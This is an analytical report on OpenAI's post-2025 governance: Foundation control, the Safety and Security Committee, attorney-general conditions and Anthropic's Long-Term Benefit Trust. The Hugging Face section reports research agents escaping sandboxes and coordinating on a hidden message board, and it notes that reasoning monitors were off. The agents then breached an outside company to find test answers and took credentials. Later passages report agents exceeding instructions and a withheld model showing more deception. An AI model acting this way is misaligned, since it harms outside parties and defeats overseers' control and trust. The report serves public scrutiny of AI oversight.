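The Foundation is the only holder of OpenAI Group's Class N stock. Under the Memorandum, as long as the Foundation has this stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it could remove directors "at any time, for any reason."

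The Foundation has the exclusive power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but not to remove them. OpenAI Group's certificate also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of nine. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this vote against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

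Removing directors over the Foundation's opposition would be hard at present. Based on the ownership figures at closing, and assuming one vote per share, its opponents would need about 90 percent of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own. They couldn't reach the required two-thirds of the vote without Microsoft. If new stock sales cut the Foundation's stake to 10 percent, they would need only 74 percent of the other shares. The Foundation would still choose the replacements for any directors removed.

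In November 2023 the Foundation's directors could fire Altman themselves. To replace OpenAI Group's chief executive today, they would have to persuade the company's directors to do it or appoint new ones who would. The two boards have mostly the same members, so in practice the Foundation's directors would be overruling or replacing themselves. By October 2026 only two of the Foundation's eleven directors were not also on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

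Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The charity's directors did try to do so in the 2023 firing, but had to back down. They had broader legal powers than the Foundation has now, so the episode is poor evidence that Class N stock would be enough in a similar crisis.

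Investors cannot cancel the Foundation's control of OpenAI. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 but had difficulty because Delaware and California regulate the charity. In their view, the Foundation still has control because of two state officials, not because investors chose it.

### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

A board that chooses directors can still be surprised by what they do. The Memorandum therefore requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

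- changes its mission, or anything else in the article of its certificate that contains the mission
- sells the company or material assets
- issues more Class N stock
- creates other stock that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions
- changes its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock
- amends its corporate governance guidelines

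These rights protect the governance structure. Without them, OpenAI Group could issue enough new voting shares to dilute the Foundation's power to choose directors. But the rights don't cover the annual budget, the choice of chief executive, ordinary contracts or lobbying. The Foundation can affect those decisions only through the directors it appoints, unless a decision raises a safety or security issue.

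In *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the news site Transformer judged the new arrangement largely consistent with the old one. Not For Private Gain called it a "significant downgrade." The second description is more accurate legally, because the charity used to have authority over every decision and now has authority only over those on a list. How much the charity had used its wider authority is a separate question.

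### The mission-only rule

On most issues, OpenAI Group's directors have the same balancing duty as the directors of any other PBC. On safety and security issues, however, the company's certificate requires them to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest," in the words of the Memorandum.

Suppose testers find that a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and that fixing the problem would take three months and cost $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the $2 billion against the danger, and could lawfully release the model if they thought the money mattered more. OpenAI Group's directors cannot consider the loss to stockholders or to employees whose shares would fall in value.

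A director could still weigh money in the decision if they believe, as OpenAI's lawyers argued in 2025, that the mission needs it. They could vote to release the model because they think losing $2 billion would help less careful companies take the lead. An outsider would have trouble telling that vote from one motivated by profit.

The rule still matters because a director who opposes a delay as too expensive must explain why the expense would be bad for humanity. It also protects cautious directors, since a stockholder who lost money from a delay could hardly sue them for ignoring an interest that the certificate told them to ignore.

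OpenAI Group can't drop the rule as easily as a website policy because the rule is in its certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, the rule is in the same article as the mission, so any change would need the Foundation's written consent.

The Memorandum is less clear about what happens if OpenAI's directors leave the rule in place but ignore it. The relevant paragraph commits OpenAI to having the rule in its certificate, so OpenAI could say it had kept its promise to California even if its directors had secretly weighed profits in a safety decision. The attorney general could reply that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duty to the mission by failing to remove OpenAI's directors.

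### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. Its members therefore owe their duty to the mission when they do committee work, even if they also sit on the company's board.

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. Its authority comes from a written consent that the charity's board adopted on September 15, 2024, before the recapitalization. Under the Memorandum, OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release.

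The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to deploy, and it sets levels of dangerous capability. The committee can decide that the policy missed something or that its thresholds are too loose. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it formally asked for two delays.

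Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board while he chairs the committee, and neither can any successor. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, without a vote, and receives the information that directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. This gives the Foundation at least one informed director who has no duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the mission.

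The Memorandum does not place this restriction on the committee's other members. It is also not entirely clear how early the committee can step in. Its oversight of "model development" suggests that its authority begins well before a release, and a pause in testing could count as a measure to reduce risk. But the text explicitly lets the committee halt only releases, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

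A committee of part-time directors also needs people who can examine a model. Under an agreement with the Foundation, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group can't end the agreement without the Foundation's consent. In principle, the Foundation could therefore assign some of the company's own researchers to help the committee.

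### Public reports and the OpenAI Charter

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Delaware's PBC law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, which the company need not make public. Publishing the report lets people outside the company compare its claims with what they know.

Like the statutory statement, though, the report comes from the company it is about. The Memorandum doesn't list what the report must contain or require an outside audit, so OpenAI Group could say how many people use ChatGPT for free and leave out every disagreement with the committee. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain said no report had appeared and asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the first one, including when the committee had used its powers and how directors who sit on both boards handle their two sets of duties.

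OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that is separate from its certificate of incorporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" of the negotiations. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate, and thinks it would have to be there to be legally binding.

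### Who decides what counts as a safety issue

Both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right depend on the phrase "safety and security," and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. The 2024 consent that sets out the committee's authority isn't public, and neither is the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The company had to give the contract to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, so his office should know more about the committee's powers than the public does.

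Releasing a model that could help build a weapon is plainly a safety decision, but other cases are harder to classify. If OpenAI Group cuts the budget of the team that monitors its models, it could call this a cost decision and balance the mission against profit. It could also treat a military contract as ordinary business, or a campaign against a new AI law as public relations. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not mentioning lobbying.

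The company's managers probably have the most influence over these cases, because they prepare the papers for each board and can describe an issue as commercial. OpenAI Group's directors then decide which standard applies to their own vote. They may have an incentive to read the phrase narrowly, since a broad reading would stop them from considering stockholders' financial interests.

The committee may be able to correct this. The mission-only rule expressly covers everything its members do in that role, so if the committee considers the monitoring budget, it must base its decision on the mission alone. Whether OpenAI Group would then have to obey depends on the unpublished contract. The committee also has to find out about the budget cut first, which is one reason the chair's access to information matters so much.

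OpenAI Group's board also decides which of its directors count as independent. A majority must be independent, meaning that they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Obsolete argued in October 2025 that four of the eight original members plausibly didn't qualify, because Altman was an employee and three others ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or could profit from its success.

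### Giving up the Class N stock

The Memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. Without the stock, the Foundation would lose the power to appoint directors and all six consent rights, because both last only as long as it holds the stock. The Memorandum doesn't tie the committee's contract to the stock in the same way, but the committee would then have to deal with a company whose directors the Foundation couldn't replace.

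Control is a charitable asset, so the Foundation's directors can't lawfully give it away. According to Obsolete, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control alone should have entitled the charity to between 20 and 40 percent of the company. At the closing valuation, that stake would be worth $100 billion to $200 billion. Giving the stock away would invite a lawsuit from an attorney general, but a sale at a high price would be harder to challenge.

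A stock market listing might raise the issue, because new investors may not want a charity to control the company. Nothing in the Memorandum ends the Foundation's powers when OpenAI Group goes public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

### What 21 days' notice allows

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate, an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. Giving up the Class N stock would presumably count as a change of control, though the Memorandum doesn't mention that case.

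After receiving the notice, the attorney general can study the proposal, demand more information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and negotiate, but can't veto the change. To stop it, the office has to persuade a court. California treats nonprofit hospitals more strictly, since their sale generally needs the attorney general's written consent. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out in 2025 that the hospital provisions don't apply to OpenAI.

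The notice is useful mainly because it comes before the change. A judge can stop a sale much more easily than undo one after investors have paid and traded their shares. The 21-day period looks short, since Delaware's review of the recapitalization took more than a year. However, a notice that omits any material fact doesn't count as filed, so an official who needed more time could say that something was missing.

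Some important changes aren't on the list. Removing the mission-only rule would need the Foundation's consent, but the 21-day requirement would apply only if the removal counted as changing the mission. A material change to the committee's authority requires advance notice, but the Memorandum doesn't specify how many days.

The attorney general can ask questions without waiting for a notice. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available to meet with the office every three months, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. These meetings could reveal gradual drift that wouldn't show up in a notice about a single transaction.

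### Who can take a dispute to court

Disputes under the Memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only California's attorney general and the charity signed it, so in practice only they can sue to enforce it. Anyone else would probably have to complain to the attorney general.

OpenAI Group isn't a party to the Memorandum, which was signed the day before the company filed its certificate of incorporation on October 28. The Foundation made the promises, though many of them concern what the company will do, such as publishing annual reports. If OpenAI Group failed to publish, the attorney general's claim under the Memorandum would be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply. A court could reasonably order the Foundation to do so because it has that power.

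The Memorandum sets no fine for a breach. A judge could order the Foundation to keep a promise, and the attorney general could argue that the state's agreement not to oppose the recapitalization no longer applied. That agreement depended on OpenAI having given accurate information and left out nothing material. The attorney general also reserved all other rights, so the state can still sue under charity law. Reversing the recapitalization would be far harder now that investors have bought billions of dollars of stock under the new structure.

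The agreement has no end date, and terminating it requires both parties' written consent. A later attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from it, and the text doesn't require a public hearing first.

### How Delaware's conditions compare

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the Foundation's power over directors, the shared mission, the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, the requirement that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Both states also required that, within a year of the recapitalization, the Foundation have a second director who doesn't sit on OpenAI Group's board.

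The main differences between the two documents are that only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison. Bonta listed the commitment to stay among his achievements when he told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Staying in California does little for humanity in general, but it helps keep OpenAI's charitable assets under his office's jurisdiction.

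OpenAI can't weaken Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's position by moving its offices, because her authority comes from the charity being incorporated in Delaware. If California settled a dispute on weak terms or lost interest, she could still enforce her own conditions. She told the Financial Times after the recapitalization that her office was "not shy" about going to court for the public.

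## Has nonprofit control changed what OpenAI does?

Nonprofit control has probably delayed a few models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked OpenAI for two delays. But nobody has publicly credited the committee with a decision about a named model. OpenAI's managers and safety staff took responsibility for the safety decisions that made news in 2026, including the one to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

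Advocacy groups published the *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026, grading OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the attorneys general. On nonprofit control, they concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent." In September, Not For Private Gain had reviewed 20 conditions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because outsiders can't check them, as with the regular meetings with the attorneys general. It thought OpenAI might be breaching three: the mission-only rule on safety and security, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent.

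### Who sits on the boards

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In July David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, joined both boards. Nine of the Foundation's ten directors then had duties to both the company and the charity. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website.

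On September 9 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee, but not to the company's board. The agreements required a second Foundation-only director by late October, so OpenAI met the deadline about six weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment a "PR move" because it came during an uproar over the company's safety practices.

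The Foundation may have chosen Christiano partly to meet the agreements' requirement for a director who wasn't on the company's board, but it could have met that requirement with another banker. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

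The appointment matters more on the committee than on the full board, where nine of eleven directors still serve both organizations. In November 2025 the committee had four members, according to Fortune (2025), and only Kolter had no seat on the company's board. If nobody has left since, two of its five members now have no duty to stockholders.

Many directors also have business interests that depend on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six such directors among the ten who were serving before Christiano joined. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Sam Altman has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. About two months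 after the Memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo held stock.

OpenAI can answer that its board decides who counts as independent and that Altman is the only director who works for the company. By that narrow standard, most of the directors are independent. The business ties don't prove that anyone put money ahead of the mission, but they give outsiders less reason to trust decisions the directors make in private.

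### The missing word "safely"

The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. The accusation goes back to *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability who compared the charity's tax returns. The 2023 version of the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The 2024 tax return, made public in November 2025, leaves out "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

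The shorter statement matches the purpose that was already in the charity's certificate of incorporation by April 2025, and the certificate, not the tax return, defines the directors' duties. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission after the recapitalization and rated OpenAI compliant on this condition. The recapitalization also added the mission-only rule on safety and security to the company's certificate, which gives safety more legal protection than it would have in an ordinary PBC.

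The edit is still some evidence of how OpenAI prefers to describe itself, and it coincided with the company's move toward a more conventional structure. Not For Private Gain raises a related worry that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI. A company with that mission would have to keep racing, whereas OpenAI could serve the mission in the certificate by helping another developer or by waiting.

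### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never intended to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Most of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. On May 12 one agent left a note for others in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents replied, and agents began using the service as a message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it.

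According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled a security incident didn't know how significant it was. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping it "was not required," Not For Private Gain reports. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing within days.

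The agents quickly set up another board. They broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and by July 12 they had taken credentials from its servers. About 1,200 agents had found the unauthorized channel, and some 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

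OpenAI has accepted much of the blame. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred," and that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

Safety and security decisions include how to test a dangerous model, whether to monitor it and when to restart, so Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI followed the mission-only rule. However, the rule binds directors, and employees seem to have made these decisions. A careless decision also doesn't prove that anyone was considering profit. The incident is better evidence that the Foundation's oversight didn't reach the people running the tests than that its directors broke the rule.

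OpenAI has described the committee's role only in the aftermath of the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. It later said it would take its findings to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that applies the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's much longer August account doesn't mention the committee, even where OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting one. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes from their sandboxes.

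The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, just before the incident. The Financial Times reported this in August, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *OpenAI Report Card* also counts four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the restructuring. OpenAI began losing safety staff while the charity had more legal power over the company than it has now.

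### Pauses and the withheld model

OpenAI slowed down several times after the incident. Its main decisions in August and September 2026 follow, with the people or policy it publicly credited.

| Date | Decision | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slow development of Astra, then unreleased | The company's Preparedness Framework |
| August 18 (announced) | Pause some training for two weeks and hold back the largest planned run | The company |
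| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards | The company |
| September 25 | Pause training of the latest models | The company |
| September 28 | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems |

The first slowdown followed tests of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's framework, which roughly means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to wait for better safeguards. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the two-week pause in training and the hold on the largest run. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted that run on August 28.

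OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company had concluded that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the slowdown. The delay was probably too short to disrupt OpenAI's commercial plans.

Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, and had not done so. In early September the framework still dated from April 2025. It didn't mention that the committee now belongs to the Foundation, or that the committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release. Staff preparing a release were therefore working from a policy that left out the Foundation's strongest power.

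In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union rules. OpenAI can be fined under California law for breaking it. The older framework calls for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level and to work with outside testers, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI thus promised less in the policy that regulators can enforce. It hasn't disclosed whether the Foundation reviewed the change.

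On September 25, OpenAI paused training again after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*.

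Three days later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and telling users what it had done. The model had become more persistent at difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and obedience. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it did what people wanted, and showed "higher levels of deception."

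This is the best public example of OpenAI giving up a planned product for safety. Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. None of these reports describes the committee as having a role in the delay.

The committee may still have played a role. In his testimony, Kolter referred to a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that it sees a model late in the process. If so, staff who withdraw a model early leave the committee with nothing to decide. A company without a charity above it could also withdraw a model early if its managers listened to their safety staff.

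### What the committee has done

In a November 2025 interview carried by UNB, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to halt a release. He said its scope includes everyday harms, such as a chatbot that damages people's mental health, as well as AI that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

He was more forthcoming under oath on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that besides making the two formal requests, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said the company had not resisted.

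Kolter's testimony is the strongest evidence that nonprofit control affects OpenAI's products, since he had firsthand knowledge and could have faced a perjury charge for lying. But he didn't name the models, say how long the delays lasted or explain the committee's reasons. The committee gained its authority in September 2024, 20 months before he testified, and about 13 of those months came before the recapitalization, so both delays could predate the present structure.

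The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused little disruption. If a model needed another week of testing anyway, a formal request for a week's delay would have changed almost nothing.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to run grants and operations. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the company "does AI research and ensures safety," and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization." He was right that the company does the research, but "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a body whose committee can stop the company's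 releases, especially from the person who chairs both boards.

Some OpenAI employees do look to the committee for protection. After OpenAI fired safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee, among others, because the committee held "oversight responsibility for safety." They denied leaking information to the press and said they had worked with outside experts within the company's norms. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and asked OpenAI to honor its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company and to keep its models' reasoning readable by monitors.

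How the committee handles such a complaint would be a better test of its independence than a delay that managers accepted without argument. OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon would be another good test, but the company hasn't disclosed whether the committee reviewed it.

### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was stock and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

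The charity's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it created the for-profit arm, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. That is 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year's end, although it received its present stake only in late October.

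The Foundation's giving has grown quickly since. It promised $25 billion in October 2025 without setting a timetable, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year for health research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience," including preparation for biological threats. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. A spokesperson said the Foundation's stake would support its mission of making sure AI benefits all of humanity.

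Not For Private Gain thinks this is too slow. The commitments are less than 1 percent of the Foundation's assets, and Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money that arrives in the 2030s may come too late to help anyone prepare. But the Foundation had almost no staff before March and would have had trouble spending billions of dollars well by December.

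Neither the amount nor the speed is evidence of control. Under the plan that OpenAI abandoned in May 2025, the charity would have lost control of the company and still paid for similar work. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that it was just as important to ask "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity."

Some spending could be evidence of the company's influence over the Foundation. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to contribute as companies, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money saved the company's stockholders an expense. Two of the Foundation's senior hires, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and former vice president Anna Makanju, also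 came from OpenAI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Both may be excellent choices, but other nonprofits fear that the Foundation will become a new kind of corporate philanthropy, Chronicle of Philanthropy reports.

Investors have little reason to object to Alzheimer's research, so a grant that OpenAI had a reason to dislike would be better evidence of the Foundation's independence. For example, the Foundation could pay outside researchers to look for faults in OpenAI's models and publish whatever they found.

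### What would have happened without the Foundation

Nobody can observe an OpenAI with the same models, staff and competitors but no charity in control. Comparing the company before and after October 2025 could at most show the effect of narrowing the charity's powers, because the charity controlled it in both periods. Even that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of OpenAI's models becoming far more capable over the same period.

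Anthropic offers a partial comparison because no charity controls it. Its models also got into outside organizations' systems during testing, and it too has slowed some releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This suggests that much of OpenAI's caution in 2026 came from pressures that the whole industry faced. But Anthropic has safeguards of its own and a different history, so it can't stand in for an ordinary company. The two companies also react to each other, and a pause by one makes it easier for the other to pause.

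OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Politicians and state officials were asking about the Hugging Face incident, and by early September California's attorney general was investigating it. Inside the company, 394 employees signed a petition calling for the industry to pace its development, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI was also preparing to sell stock to the public, and another break-in could have hurt the share price. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing power in September and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Holding back a training run could have eased that shortage. Together, these pressures might have led to much the same pauses under an ordinary board.

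The committee may also have influence that outsiders can't see. Safety staff who expect Kolter's committee to reject a model have a good reason to fix or withdraw it first, and they can use the committee's power in arguments with managers who want to launch. If that happens often, the committee will rarely need to refuse anything, and outsiders won't be able to distinguish it from a committee that approves whatever managers send it.

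The most useful evidence would be a case in which managers wanted to release a model and the committee made them wait. The two delays that Kolter described may include such a case. If OpenAI published which models were delayed, when the committee intervened and what the company's own safety staff had recommended beforehand, outsiders could tell whether the Foundation had changed the outcome.

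## How does Anthropic protect its mission without a charity in control?

Anthropic has never had a charity above it, so it needed another way to hold its directors to its mission. In 2023 Anthropic explained that becoming a PBC wasn't enough, because the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but only stockholders can hold them to account. Many companies also pay directors partly in stock, which gives them another reason to favor profit.

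To protect its mission, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder that can choose directors but can't make money from the company. The trust now has the right to elect most of the board. When Anthropic listed its stock in November 2026, it also gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

### A stockholder with nothing to gain

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning it exists to carry out an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people. It has the same aim as Anthropic, and its trustees must use their powers to make sure the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit. Any PBC's directors must strike the same balance. Unlike a charity's directors, the trustees therefore don't have to put the mission first.

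The Trust owns one share of Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors but carries no right to dividends or to any of the company's value.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. According to Zinner's (2026) account of the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had insulated the trustees from any financial interest in the company, but it didn't disclose their pay.

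Anthropic doesn't expect the trustees to run the business, but they could give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be the first to release them.

### How the Trust's power grew

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to improve the legal design. It then created the Class T stock and promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, gaining seats as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic said that a gradual start would let it correct an untested structure, and that young companies often work best with few people to satisfy.

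In December 2023 the Trust elected one of five directors, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The first director it announced was Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent and joined the board in 2024. The 2024 blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether he was appointed on schedule. Outsiders couldn't check because Anthropic had published few details of the arrangement.

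The Trust later chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. On April 14, 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. More than a year before the deadline, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board, in a statement quoted by Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor.

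The Trust's majority on the board lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees still hadn't replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), who had read the company's certificate of incorporation. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust, and the certificate gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie. For at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing to go public and redesigning its stock, the trustees didn't use their right to choose a majority of the board, though they may have been looking for the right person.

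### Who can enforce the Trust, and who can change it

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their job. The Trust's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust agreement lets Anthropic sue, as well as groups of stockholders that have owned enough of the company for long enough. The public has no such right, so trustees who were too lenient with Anthropic would have little to fear. Anthropic and its investors would have more reason to sue trustees who were too strict.

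Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust arrangement to have the consent of both the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But it also added "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority increases as the Trust gains power. Anthropic said it wanted to make the Trust hard to undo, but also that few people get such a thing right on the first try.

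Fried and Reiter praised this feature as a "kill switch" for overreaching guardians and, according to Fortune (2026), consider Anthropic the better model because of it. Critics see the same feature as the Trust's main weakness. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2024 that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

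Outsiders couldn't settle this from the documents available before the listing. As loops read the certificate, converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent, so any power to override the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. The certificate also referred to a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the Trust appointed directors. In October 2026 loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements.

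### Five classes of stock

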